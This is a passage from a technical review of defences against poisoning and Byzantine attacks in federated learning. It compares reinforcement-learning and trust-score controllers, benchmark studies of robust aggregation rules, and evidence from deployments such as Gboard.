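FLARE's threshold changes from round to round, but its designers wrote the formula for it in advance. Other methods add a controller, a second process that monitors training and adjusts the threshold, the clients' weights or the aggregation rule. Most of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program observes the state of a system, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The program learns by trial and error a policy, which is a way of choosing actions that brings as much reward as possible over time.

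### The trust-aware Q-network

Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, describes a controller that raises or lowers each client's trust score. Each round has four steps:

1. The server measures three anomaly signals for each client: the cosine between the client's model and the global model, the deviation of its length from the median length, and the change in accuracy on a validation set when the server applies the client's update.
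2. It updates its belief about whether the client is malicious with Bayes' rule, which combines the previous belief with the probability of the new signals.
3. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action, receives all the signals and beliefs. The controller then chooses to increase, reduce or hold each trust score.
4. The server multiplies each client's model by its trust score and its share of the data, and adds up the results.

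Suppose the server starts with a 20% belief that a client is malicious, and the signals it observes each round are twice as likely if the client is malicious as if it is benign. The server's belief rises to 67% after three rounds and 89% after five.

The controller's reward is validation accuracy plus a term for correctly penalising malicious clients, minus terms for penalising benign clients and for the backdoor's success. Computing it requires knowing which clients are malicious and what triggers the backdoor. A real operator knows neither, so the controller could learn from this reward only in a simulation.

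Palit trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds, with five of ten clients per round and a Dirichlet α of 0.5. Backdoor attacks came from 20% of the participants. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

| Controller | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 61.5 | 41.4 |
| Q-learning with a linear formula | 16.0 | 30.4 |
| Policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly | 15.9 | 26.9 |
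| Random actions | 16.3 | 36.1 |

The paper claims a substantial advantage over static robust rules, but this comparison includes neither those rules nor plain averaging. The failure of the other controllers is also suspicious. A backdoor normally leaves accuracy on clean images almost unchanged, so even random trust scores should produce a usable model if the weights add up to 1, but in the printed formula they do not. If five clients with equal datasets all have a trust score of 0.8, every parameter of the new model is a fifth smaller than the clients' average. The Q-network may have outperformed the other controllers mainly because it learned not to shrink the model.

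The results also give little sign that the controller found the attackers. Palit measured detection by the chance that the server ranks a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random benign one, where guessing would score 50%. In the main experiment, this chance fell from 73% in the first round to 50% in the last, although evidence from earlier rounds should have improved detection. Over the same period, the backdoor's success rate rose from 1% to 43%.

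Removing the validation signal raised backdoor success from 42.8% to 45.4%, and using only the cosine raised it to 47.0%. These differences are within the variation between runs, which was four to six points. Palit presents the reduced signals as a stand-in for secure aggregation, but secure aggregation would hide each client's cosine too.

### AdaAggRL and the stability of clients' data

A benign client trains on the same data throughout, so its updates should keep pointing to similar data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, base a defence called AdaAggRL on this idea. For each client, the server starts with 16 blank images and adjusts them for 30 steps until they would produce a gradient in roughly the same direction as the client's update. A pre-trained network then converts the images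 into features, and the server computes four similarities:

- the client's current features compared with its previous ones
- its current features compared with the average of all participants
- its previous features compared with that average
- the gradient of the reconstructed images compared with the client's actual update, as a check on the reconstruction.

The controller chooses how to weight the four similarities in a client's score and what fraction of the highest score to use as the cut-off. If three clients score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and the fraction is 0.6, the cut-off is 0.54 and the server excludes the third client. Each exclusion adds one to a client's counter and each accepted round subtracts one. The server divides the client's weight by λ raised to the power of this counter. With λ = 2, a client returning after three consecutive exclusions has a quarter of its normal weight, because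 the accepted round lowers its counter from three to two.

Like FLARE's consistency score, comparing a client with its own past can miss a consistent attacker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that some attackers' reconstructed data differed from benign data in a stable way, and that the defence worked less well without the comparisons to the average. However, these comparisons also lower the scores of benign clients with unusual data. The paper suggests that the controller can give these comparisons less weight when clients are heterogeneous, but this would also make consistent attackers harder to detect.

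The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with 10 selected for each of 500 rounds. In one attack, the malicious clients also used reinforcement learning to find harmful updates. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Method | Boosted updates | Reversed direction | Fang attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 44.8 | 73.1 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| Median after norm clipping | 70.9 | 73.6 | 60.5 | 11.5 |
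| Krum | 72.4 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 9.0 |
| FLTrust | 57.9 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 64.5 |
| AdaAggRL | 74.5 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

AdaAggRL leads the next best method by one to three points against the first three attacks and by eleven against the learned attack. Random client selection may explain why the median did so much worse without clipping. In about 13 of 500 rounds, at least half of the ten selected clients are malicious, and only clipping limits the damage in those rounds.

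The accuracies in the learned-attack column are less precise than they look. Of the 25 accuracies the paper reports for the other methods under this attack across all datasets, 24 are multiples of 1/200 or 1/32, which suggests very small test samples. If the test sample had 200 images, FLTrust's 64.5% would have a standard error of about three points, so an eleven-point lead would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

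AdaAggRL took 7.2 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, twice as long as FLTrust but less time than Krum. A greater drawback is that the server tries to reconstruct the data that federated learning is supposed to keep private. According to the 2024 preprint, the reconstructed images show no discernible detail after 30 steps. The server still needs every client's separate update, which rules out secure aggregation.

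### Choosing an aggregation rule in each round

Some controllers select the aggregation rule instead of adjusting the clients' weights. SARA, an early example, favours the rules that have earned the most reward so far. Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025) object in *FedStrategist* that SARA ignores the conditions of the current round. Their controller measures how much the updates vary in length, how well their directions agree, and how long the mean update is. It uses these measurements to predict the reward for each of three rules, the plain mean, the median and Krum. It then adds a bonus for rules it has rarely tried and picks the rule with the highest total.

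The controller's reward is the change in accuracy on a small validation set, minus λ times a penalty for the aggregation rule it uses. Haque and colleagues set the penalty at 0.1 for the mean, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum. They tested the controller on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Setting | Mean | Median | Krum | Controller |
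|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, attackers enlarge their updates | 20.2 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| α = 0.5, attackers match the average length | 39.4 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 38.8 |
| α = 10, attackers enlarge their updates | 43.3 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 44.3 |

The controller was first or a close second in all three settings, which no fixed rule achieved. But the paper's explanation does not match its results. It calls Krum the best fixed rule at α = 10, where Krum was the worst. It also says the controller learned a cautious policy at α = 0.5, but the controller chose the plain mean in 92% to 94% of rounds at every λ tested.

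Haque and colleagues describe a high λ as risk-averse, although it increases the penalty on robust rules and so favours the mean. If the reward expresses accuracy as a fraction, then at λ = 0.5 the median must improve accuracy by 15 percentage points more than the mean in a single round to offset its larger penalty.

The mean may have been the right choice anyway. In the first and third settings, attackers multiply an honest update by about five. If they keep the same direction in the second setting but match the average length, their updates are almost honest. Haque and colleagues call the mean's model compromised despite its high accuracy, but they report no measurement of the damage.

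*Trust-Aware Reinforcement Selection for Robust Federated Learning under Adaptive Adversaries* (Ahmed, Obaidat and colleagues, 2025) presents TARS, which adds trust scores to the selection of aggregation rules. The server scores each client by its error on validation data, the cosine between its model and the global model, and the length of its update, then smooths the scores over time. The controller takes the previous accuracy and loss and the average trust as input, and selects a rule such as Krum, the median or FLTrust. Its reward rises with accuracy and average trust and falls with loss.

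The trust term cannot help the controller compare rules within a round, because the server computes it before choosing a rule. Learning would also be slow. Even with only three levels for each of the three observed numbers and four rules to choose from, the server would have to learn 108 values, and a 30-round run could update at most 30 of them.

Ahmed and colleagues report results for ten clients, two of them Byzantine, under label flipping and random noise. On CIFAR-10 after 30 rounds, they give 80.5% for TARS, 77.6% for FLTrust, 76.9% for SARA and 58.7% for Krum, but another table gives 82% for TARS after the same number of rounds. These figures are weak evidence because the paper describes its numbers as consistent with cited literature or derived by "careful synthesis of referenced figures", so it is unclear which ones come from experiments.

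The paper also reports how often each method used the best rule on MNIST. The shares for four fixed methods (plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean or median, and FLTrust) add up to 160%, but their total cannot exceed 100% if only one rule is best in each round.

A server can also vary its rule at random, without learning which one to use. In *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024), the server draws a rule each round so that attackers cannot predict it. The paper's convergence theorem holds only if the server is likely enough to draw a rule that withstands the attack. If one of three equally likely rules fails, the attack succeeds in a third of the rounds. Random choice would be a useful baseline for FedStrategist and TARS, but neither paper includes it.

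A selector's performance depends on the rules it can choose from. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* proposes a selector that doesn't need to know the number of adversaries, along with an attack called Trapsetter. Against this selector, Trapsetter reduced accuracy by 8–10% more than earlier attacks did.

### A controller with written rules

Shepherd, Dagiuklas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trust Coordination for Federated Learning through Adaptive Thresholding*, propose a controller for industrial networks. They call it agentic, but it uses neither reinforcement learning nor a language model. The server tracks each client's trust score, the similarity and volatility of its updates, and how regularly it takes part, as well as the model's overall loss. It then classifies the system into one of three states:

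- Normal: the server leaves the settings alone.
- Degraded: it adjusts the trust cut-off and the rate at which old evidence fades, and temporarily excludes clients with low trust.
- Stabilising: it gradually relaxes both settings and readmits excluded clients.

This controller has no reward to maximise, and an operator can see which state led to an exclusion. It uses trends over several rounds, so a brief disturbance should not trigger an intervention. However, the paper doesn't specify the numerical conditions for entering a state or how far the settings should move. Shepherd and colleagues have not yet run experiments, and their graphs show the results they expect, based on their earlier trust system.

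The readmission rule could undo a correct exclusion. If the server excludes two attackers and the model recovers as a result, the server treats that recovery as the signal to readmit them. The attackers could then repeat the cycle unless their low trust scores kept them out.

### New attacks, clean data and training without attackers

A learned policy depends on the attacks and data its designers simulated. The AdaAggRL preprint describes training the attacker and defence in turn. The attacker first learned to beat the other defences, and the researchers trained a temporary defence against it. The attacker then adapted to that defence, and the researchers trained the final defence against the improved attack before testing it. The attacker did not adapt to the final defence, so the high accuracy under the learned attack does not show how AdaAggRL would handle an unfamiliar one. Wang, Zhang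 and colleagues suggest that a future attacker could keep its reconstructed data stable while searching for harmful updates.

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses unfamiliar attacks. The server first trains a policy against many simulated attacks, then continues to adjust it during the real training, for 50 rounds on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10. The paper reports that the pre-trained policy failed without this adjustment, and that adjusting a random starting policy failed too. The first failure suggests that other controllers trained only in simulation may also fail. The method still assumes that the real attack resembles a simulated one, and an attacker that changed its behaviour every few rounds might keep the policy out of date.

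Tests on several data splits do not show whether a policy transfers between them. Palit's controller reached 46.5% accuracy with 61.1% backdoor success at α = 0.1, and 67.1% accuracy with 44.2% backdoor success at α = 5. AdaAggRL did best on a very uneven split of MNIST, where two random images from one client share a label 81% of the time. Neither paper specifies whether the controller was trained from scratch for each split, which would be a much easier test than applying an already trained policy to a new split.

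Most of the controllers also need clean data:

| Controller | Data the server needs | Test without attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware Q-network | validation set; identities of malicious clients for the reward | none |
| AdaAggRL | the clients' average error for the reward | close to plain averaging |
| FedStrategist | validation set | none |
| TARS | validation set | none |
| Agentic trust controller | some measure of the model's loss | no experiments |

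AdaAggRL does not use a root dataset, but its reward is the drop in average error on all clients' data, which the server cannot measure by itself. Li and colleagues require a root dataset, a random sample of the clients' data, and enlarge it with an image generator for the simulation. If such a sample omits an unusual group of clients, the policy gets no reward for protecting them.

Without attackers, AdaAggRL was about as accurate as plain averaging on MNIST and on a dataset of clothing images, and slightly more accurate after 500 rounds on MNIST with uneven data. The controller can set its cut-off to zero, so it could have learned to accept every client, but the paper does not report how many benign clients it excluded. The comparison also omits CIFAR-10, the hardest of the paper's four datasets.

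## Independent comparisons and tests against changing behaviour

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Two larger comparisons tested many rules against the same attacks, but the same group ran both and included its own rule in each. Neither comparison covers trust scores. The best evidence on those comes from papers in which other researchers tested older methods only as baselines for their own.

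### Eight robust rules under the same attacks

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, simulated 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Besides Krum, the trimmed mean and the two medians, they tested four other rules:

- AutoGM, a geometric median that also adjusts each client's weight
- centred clipping
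- clustering, which splits the clients into two groups by the directions of their updates and averages the larger group
- clipped clustering, their own rule, which first shortens long updates to the median length of all updates since training began.

Clipped clustering therefore needs neither f̂ nor a preset length M.

The attackers sent noise, flipped their labels, reversed their gradients, used ALIE, or used inner product manipulation (IPM), in which they know the average benign update and jointly send updates that oppose it. IPM had a mild and an extreme version, for a total of six attack settings. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent when clients take 50 training steps per round. The attack columns average the six settings equally.

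| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Similar data, attacks | α = 0.1, no attack | α = 0.1, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 80.2 | 42.3 | 63.4 | 32.9 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 25.1 |
| Geometric median | 72.9 | 58.5 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| AutoGM | 73.1 | 67.4 | 30.1 | 26.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.7 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 37.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8 | 71.4 | 63.0 | 39.7 |
| Centred clipping | 80.0 | 45.1 | 63.4 | 34.3 |
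| Clustering | 80.2 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 32.6 |
| Clipped clustering | 79.7 | 75.8 | 62.5 | 44.1 |

Clipped clustering, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median rank in the top three in both attack columns. Krum ranks fourth when clients have similar data but falls to eighth at α = 0.1, where even the undefended mean does better on average. No rule is reliable at α = 0.1. Clipped clustering drops to 24.3% when attackers reverse their gradients, and the coordinate-wise median to 17.0% under the extreme version of IPM.

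When clients sent one gradient per round, heterogeneity alone made some rules fail. At α = 0.1 without attackers, the plain mean reached 81.2% accuracy and clipped clustering 76.8%, but Krum and the coordinate-wise median stayed at 10.0%, no better than guessing. In the no-attack experiments of Yang and colleagues, the trimmed mean also ended at 10% at its highest f̂, where it becomes a coordinate-wise median.

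Without an attack, the trimmed mean's accuracy equals the plain mean's to two decimals in all four MNIST settings. That would be very unlikely if the rule had trimmed anything, so the experimenters probably set f̂ to zero when there were no attackers. The results therefore don't show that setting f̂ above zero as a precaution is harmless when there are no attackers. Chen and colleagues did test that case in their grid, where f̂ = 4 lowered accuracy by 17 points at α = 0.1.

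Some rules were much more accurate under ALIE than without attackers. On MNIST at α = 0.1, with 50 training steps per round, Krum's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 96.4% and the geometric median's from 46.6% to 96.4%. ALIE attackers all send the same update, which is close to the benign average. Krum, the geometric median and AutoGM have identical accuracies here, which suggests that all three kept returning the attackers' update. On this easy dataset, that update was evidently a better estimate of the benign average than any single benign client's update, which shows how much accuracy a rule can lose by following one client.

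Li, Ngai and Voigt also varied the share of Byzantine clients, but only when clients held similar data. One attacker among 20, using the mild version of IPM, lowered the accuracy of Krum, the geometric median and AutoGM by about 10%. At the same share, centred clipping and simple clustering were vulnerable to noise, reversed gradients and extreme IPM. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and clipped clustering tolerated most attacks, especially when there were few attackers.

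### The Blades benchmark

*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) presents a software suite for such comparisons and reports about 1,500 training runs, covering six rules, six attacks and shares of Byzantine clients from 0% to 40%. The datasets included CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (clothing images) and motion records from the phones of 30 volunteers. Each volunteer is a client in the motion dataset, so its heterogeneity comes from real people instead of a Dirichlet split.

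DnC, clipped clustering and SignGuard, which each combine several techniques, were more robust overall than the medians and the trimmed mean. SignGuard filters updates by length and by the signs of their values. Of the three rules, only DnC needs to know the number of attackers, so having that information did not determine the ranking.

The results changed with the training procedure. On Fashion MNIST with one gradient per round, attackers that reversed their gradients did little damage to any rule, even when they made up 30% of clients. With 20 training steps per round, the same attack broke four of the six rules when 15% of clients were attackers, and DnC failed at 5%. ALIE and Min-Max, by contrast, did more harm with one gradient per round. The designers of DnC and SignGuard had tested only the one-gradient procedure when they claimed robustness with up to 20% Byzantine clients. *Blades*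 concludes that researchers may have overrated the robustness of existing defences because they tested them too narrowly.

With 20 steps per round, clipped clustering did best against most attacks. The group that ran the benchmark also invented clipped clustering, so another group would need to confirm the result.

Heterogeneity and privacy noise both made attacks more effective. ALIE did much more damage on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 than at larger values. When clients added strong noise to protect their data (ε = 1), making 10% of clients Byzantine was enough to reduce every rule's accuracy on Fashion MNIST to nearly that of random guessing, while weak noise (ε = 100) made little difference. These results make the gain attributed to privacy noise in the FLARE experiments even harder to explain.

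### Trust scores as baselines in other papers

Researchers who propose a third method have little reason to favour one baseline over another, but also little reason to tune any of them well. Rahman and colleagues compare their own method, AntiFLipper, with three preset rules and two score-based or clustering methods. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all rounds, when 40% of clients flip their labels.

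| Baseline | MNIST, similar data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51.9 | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 96.1 | 63.9 | 60.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.2 | 63.8 | 59.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 97.5 | 32.9 | 44.1 |
| FLAME | 97.4 | 67.3 | 37.8 |
| FoolsGold | 0.4 | 70.1 | 56.0 |

On CIFAR-10, FLAME is three points ahead of the coordinate-wise median when clients have similar data, but 23 points behind it under mild heterogeneity (α = 1). FLAME's minimum cluster size may explain the reversal. With 20 clients, the cluster needs at least 11 members, and only 12 clients are benign. If two benign clients have unusual updates, any permitted cluster of the remaining clients must include an attacker. The median has no such cutoff and loses only three points at α = 1.

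FLTrust has had mixed results as a baseline. It beat Multi-Krum under all four attacks in the DP2Guard experiments, but in the AdaAggRL experiments it clearly beat Krum only against the learned attack. In the 5G experiment on hybrid reputation, it trailed Bulyan by 22 points. These results do not support ranking score-based methods above preset ones in general.

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* reviews the earlier comparisons and finds no rule that they recommend for every situation. It also notes that the proportion of attackers can change during training, so a rule that suits the first rounds may not suit later ones.

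### An argument against new rules

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that the old rules are good enough if the server first makes the updates more alike. They object that many newer defences need a clean dataset, which a server can rarely obtain because it doesn't know how the clients' data are distributed. Their method, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates in four steps:

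1. The server records the largest and the smallest value in each coordinate, which gives two extreme vectors.
2. It measures the distance from each client's update to the nearer of these two vectors.
3. It takes the update with the greatest distance and makes m copies of it.
4. It applies the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median to the clients' updates and the copies together.

The copies reduce the overall variance, which should make malicious updates harder to disguise, but they also multiply the influence of one client. In the earlier example, eight benign clients average 1.25 and two attackers send 100. The extremes are 0.8 and 100, so the server picks the unusual benign client at 3.0. Adding five copies of that client's update raises the median from 1.05 to 3.0. In a real model, the distance covers all the parameters, so a single odd value would not decide the choice. Still, once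 m reaches n − 1, the chosen update and its copies form a majority, and the median returns that one client's update, as Krum does.

Fang and colleagues prove that FoundationFL converges under their assumptions, which include a benign majority. They also report that it clearly outperformed existing methods in tests with six datasets, 12 attacks and ten aggregation rules. They assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every client's update, but not the synthetic updates, because the server is secure. This restriction is hard to justify, since the synthetic updates are copies that the attacker could calculate from the clients' updates using a published formula.

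The paper supports keeping the old rules as the last step of aggregation. The operator must still set m and, with the trimmed mean, the number of values to trim. FoundationFL is also a new defence that its own designers tested, so it needs the same independent checks as the methods it would replace.

### Clients that change their behaviour

FLARE is one of the few systems whose designers tested them against clients that alternate between good and bad rounds. The next table shows how many points of accuracy FLARE lost when Younesi and colleagues removed one component, with 20% of clients malicious. Each number is an average over MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

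| Component removed | Flipped labels | Noise | Enlarged updates | Alternating clients | ALIE | Statistical Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal score | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Reputation decay | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Soft exclusion | 7.1 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 9.1 |

The temporal score and reputation decay both use earlier rounds. Removing either lowered accuracy more against alternating clients than against the three simpler attacks, but it lowered accuracy even more against ALIE and Statistical Mimicry, which do not depend on changing behaviour. Removing soft exclusion, which needs no memory, also lowered accuracy more against alternating clients than against the simpler attacks. The table is therefore only weak evidence that memory helps specifically against changing behaviour. The last two columns need particular caution because the complete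 system's accuracies used to calculate them duplicate its detection scores, as noted earlier. The alternating clients also kept to a fixed rate of bad rounds, and a client that adjusted its behaviour to its own reputation would be a harder test.

Relying on clients' past behaviour can also do harm when that behaviour changes. In *Blades*, where the attackers stayed the same throughout, client momentum (a running average of each client's gradients) consistently made the aggregation rules more robust to the ALIE attack on CIFAR-10. But running averages failed in the DynaBRO experiment, where a new group of attackers took over every 100 rounds.

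### Collusion and new identities

The results of Li, Ngai and Voigt give a rough measure of how much coordination strengthens an attack. IPM attackers all know the benign average and send the same update, while attackers that flip labels, reverse gradients or add noise act separately. The table gives the average accuracy of the coordinate-wise median on CIFAR-10 with 50 training steps per round.

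| Clients' data | Separate attackers | IPM attackers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 75.7% | 65.7% | 10 points |
| α = 0.1 | 45.5% | 18.8% | 27 points |

Coordination did far more damage when benign clients' updates already differed from one another. Part of the difference comes from the attackers' extra knowledge, whose effect the experiment does not separate from that of coordination. ALIE attackers also coordinate, but with many training steps per round they harmed the median less than IPM attackers did.

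FLARE keeps reputations, but its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to 29% under ALIE, so reputations do not solve this problem by themselves. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated label-flippers might stay close to AntiFLipper's threshold, and they have no bound on the damage such a group could do.

The evidence on clients that rejoin under new identities is weaker still. Younesi and colleagues assume that nobody can forge an identity, and AntiFLipper's attackers can only change labels, so neither team measured the effect. FLARE's constants suggest that an excluded client could get back in this way, because a newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5 and the exclusion cut-off can't exceed 0.45 if the convergence measure runs from 0 to 1.

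Preset rules keep no records, so a client gains nothing by replacing one identity with another. Adding identities can still weaken these rules, because each one increases f and may push it above f̂. A server that cannot verify identities is therefore vulnerable under both kinds of method. Even if most registered clients are benign, most of the people or organisations behind them may not be.

### Weaknesses in how researchers test defences

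A defence's rank against standard attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to an attacker who has studied it. Li, Ngai and Voigt's clipped clustering ranked first against standard attacks with 25% Byzantine clients, but did worse against an attack they designed specifically for it. Under that attack, it tolerated up to 15% Byzantine clients with little loss when clients sent one gradient per round and had similar data. With heterogeneous data, training diverged at 15%. In *Blades*, SignGuard resisted the original ALIE and Min-Max attacks but became vulnerable when the experimenters adapted them to the statistics it checks.

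Centred clipping did poorly in the 2023 comparison, but its clipping radius was probably so large that it hardly ever shortened an update. With one gradient per round on MNIST, its accuracy was within 0.01 points of the plain mean's in ten of 14 settings. If the radius was that large, the rule was nearly equivalent to the plain mean, and the comparison provides almost no evidence of how centred clipping performs at a suitable radius.

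Four aggregation rules tested in *Blades* failed on Fashion MNIST when only 10% of clients sent noise, partly because the benign clients' own gradients grew out of control after the attack disturbed the model. Limiting the gradients' length and normalising the values inside the network both reduced the problem. The aggregation rules would have seemed responsible for all of the damage if the experiment had measured only final accuracy.

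In one test of the attack on clipped clustering, the model's loss on MNIST rose above 100,000 while its accuracy stayed at 92%. The attack had distorted the model's class probabilities without changing which class was most probable, and accuracy depends only on whether that class is correct. Any application that uses the probabilities, for example to decide when a person should check a result, would have been unreliable.

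Neither comparison counts how many benign updates each rule removed, so the accuracies cannot show which clients lost influence.

The tests differ from large deployments in several ways. Both comparisons had every client take part in every round, because random selection sometimes produces a Byzantine majority, which breaks the rules' basic assumption. The results therefore leave out a problem that a server with millions of phones cannot avoid. The datasets are also small, with tiny images and short sensor records. Some papers on trust scores report only short training runs, of ten rounds in FedAgain's main experiments and 20 in the study of loss trends. Reputations in OpenCLAW-Nexus needed about 50 rounds to separate benign from unreliable participants, so a short test can miss both the benefits and the long-term errors of remembering clients' past behaviour.

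Younesi and colleagues chose FLARE's main constants with a grid search on 10% of the training data. They also checked some of the multipliers in its scoring formula on the same three datasets used in the results, under various attacks. An operator has no such pool of client data and doesn't know the attack in advance. The published accuracy therefore reflects tuning that a real deployment could not easily repeat.

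### The constants that adaptive methods still fix

Adaptive methods replace f̂ with other numbers. The table lists the main ones and what a suitable value depends on.

| Method | Constants that remain | A suitable value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | cosine cut-off of 0; size and content of the root dataset | how well the root data match the clients' data |
| FLAME | minimum cluster size; noise level λ | number of unusual benign clients; size of the model |
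| DP2Guard | separation factor a; weight of earlier scores | how benign updates vary |
| Clipped clustering | two clusters; clipping at the median length | number of unusual benign clients |
| FLARE | at least 21 | size of the model; how often clients take part; speed of training |
| Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | distances 3 and 7; memory ρ | size and scale of the model |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus | 95% retention of old evidence; starting counts; 100-cycle wait for newcomers | how often clients take part |
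| AntiFLipper | update rate 0.1; cut-off 0.0005; six violations; first check in round three | number of clients |
| AdaAggRL | penalty base λ; reconstruction settings; attacks used in training | how far real attacks resemble the simulated ones |
| FedStrategist | penalties of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8; their weight λ | how much accuracy improves per round |

The settings counted for FLARE are nine listed constants, nine more in the procedure that weights its three scores, the starting reputation, the fraction of the threshold at which exclusion begins, and the length of the history it considers. Testing every combination of three values for the nine listed constants would take 3⁹, or 19,683, training runs, about 13 times as many as the whole *Blades* study. With 16 clients, f̂ has only eight possible values, and Chen and colleagues tested all of them.

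Sensitivity tests gave mixed results. Accuracy fell sharply when Hybrid Reputation Aggregation used a larger upper distance, and when FLTrust faced an attack with skewed root data. AntiFLipper found all the attackers with the same cut-off at both 20 and 100 clients. *Advancing Hybrid Defense* cites tests by centred clipping's designers in which the rule stayed stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000. But centred clipping closely matched the plain mean in the 2023 comparison, so this stability does not guarantee that a radius will work elsewhere.

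Replacing f̂ makes the operator's task easier when the remaining constants are few and adjust to the updates. Clipping at the median length, for example, requires no knowledge of the model's scale. FLTrust also removes the need to guess the number of attackers, but the operator must collect representative data instead. This helps considerably if the operator is a hospital group with a shared, carefully labelled sample, but does little for a service whose users differ in ways it cannot observe.

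Methods such as FLARE are probably harder to configure than those that use f̂, the assumed number of compromised clients. An operator can discuss with the participating hospitals whether more than two of them might be compromised, but has no comparable basis for choosing a penalty severity of 0.5. There is also evidence about which error in f̂ is safer when clients have similar data. In the CIFAR-10 grid, setting f̂ too low harmed the model for such clients far more than setting it too high. For many of the adaptive constants, no published test shows which error is safer.

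## Evidence from deployed federated learning

Few simulations reproduce the conditions under which companies and consortia run federated learning. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) divides deployments into two types. Cross-device systems train on thousands to billions of phones or similar devices and pick a small fraction for each round. Cross-silo systems join up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, which all take part in every round. Google has published detailed figures for one cross-device system, its Android keyboard Gboard, which learns to predict the next word from what people type.

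### How often a phone returns

A server can build up a reputation for a client only if that client returns, but *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) assumes that each phone will probably take part only once in a task. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that phones typically have no identifier.

Phones that train Gboard's models can take part more often than that. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) chose rounds of at least 6,500 phones and estimated that the populations for different language tasks range from 0.8 million to 16.6 million. Two English-language models trained for 1,200 rounds, according to *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024), while other models take several thousand. The table gives the average number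 of times each phone takes part. The last column uses the earlier example of weak evidence, in which an attacker's anomaly scores are half a standard deviation above those of benign clients.

| Phones in the population | Times in 1,200 rounds | Times in 3,000 rounds | Chance of misjudging a client after 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 9.8 | 24.4 | 11% |
| 4.21 million (Spanish in Spain) | 1.9 | 4.6 | 30% |
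| 16.6 million | 0.5 | 1.2 | 39% |

These records reach their full length only at the end of training, and halfway through they are half as long. Some reputation rules would also erase them. OpenCLAW-Nexus, for example, keeps 95% of its old evidence after each round. If the phones in the smallest population take turns, each returns after about 123 rounds, when only 0.2% of the evidence from its last visit remains. To preserve the records, the server would have to discount a phone's old evidence each time the phone returns, rather than every round.

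Privacy rules shorten the records further. Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee when each phone contributes rarely and at long intervals, so Gboard puts a timer on the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one contribution per 144 hours, or about five a month. As *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes, the phone stores the time it last took part, so the server can enforce the interval without tracking individual phones.

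### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1% of phones. For attackers who break into the device and send arbitrary updates, they put the limit at 0.01%. Earlier research on untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%. The new limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counting attackers in a live system.

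The main argument is that compromising 25% of clients would be expensive. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones. A cheap phone costs about $25, and the attacker must also bypass its security, avoid malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone who could do all this might earn more from stolen passwords or advertising fraud.

The argument is weaker for small populations, because an attacker pays per phone. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. In Gboard's smallest population, 0.01% is only 80 phones, which would cost $2,000, and even 1% would cost $200,000. The attacker would also have engineering costs, but these do not grow in proportion to the number of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator already blocks fake accounts, so their limits depend on good identity checks.

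If the limits are right, f̂ is much easier to choose for large rounds. With 0.1% of clients Byzantine, a round of 6,500 phones contains 6.5 attackers on average and no more than 16 in over 99.9% of rounds. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 16 would remove only 0.5% of the values in each coordinate. A benign group of up to 16 phones, such as those used by speakers of a rare dialect, could still lose all its influence.

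### Simulations with few attackers

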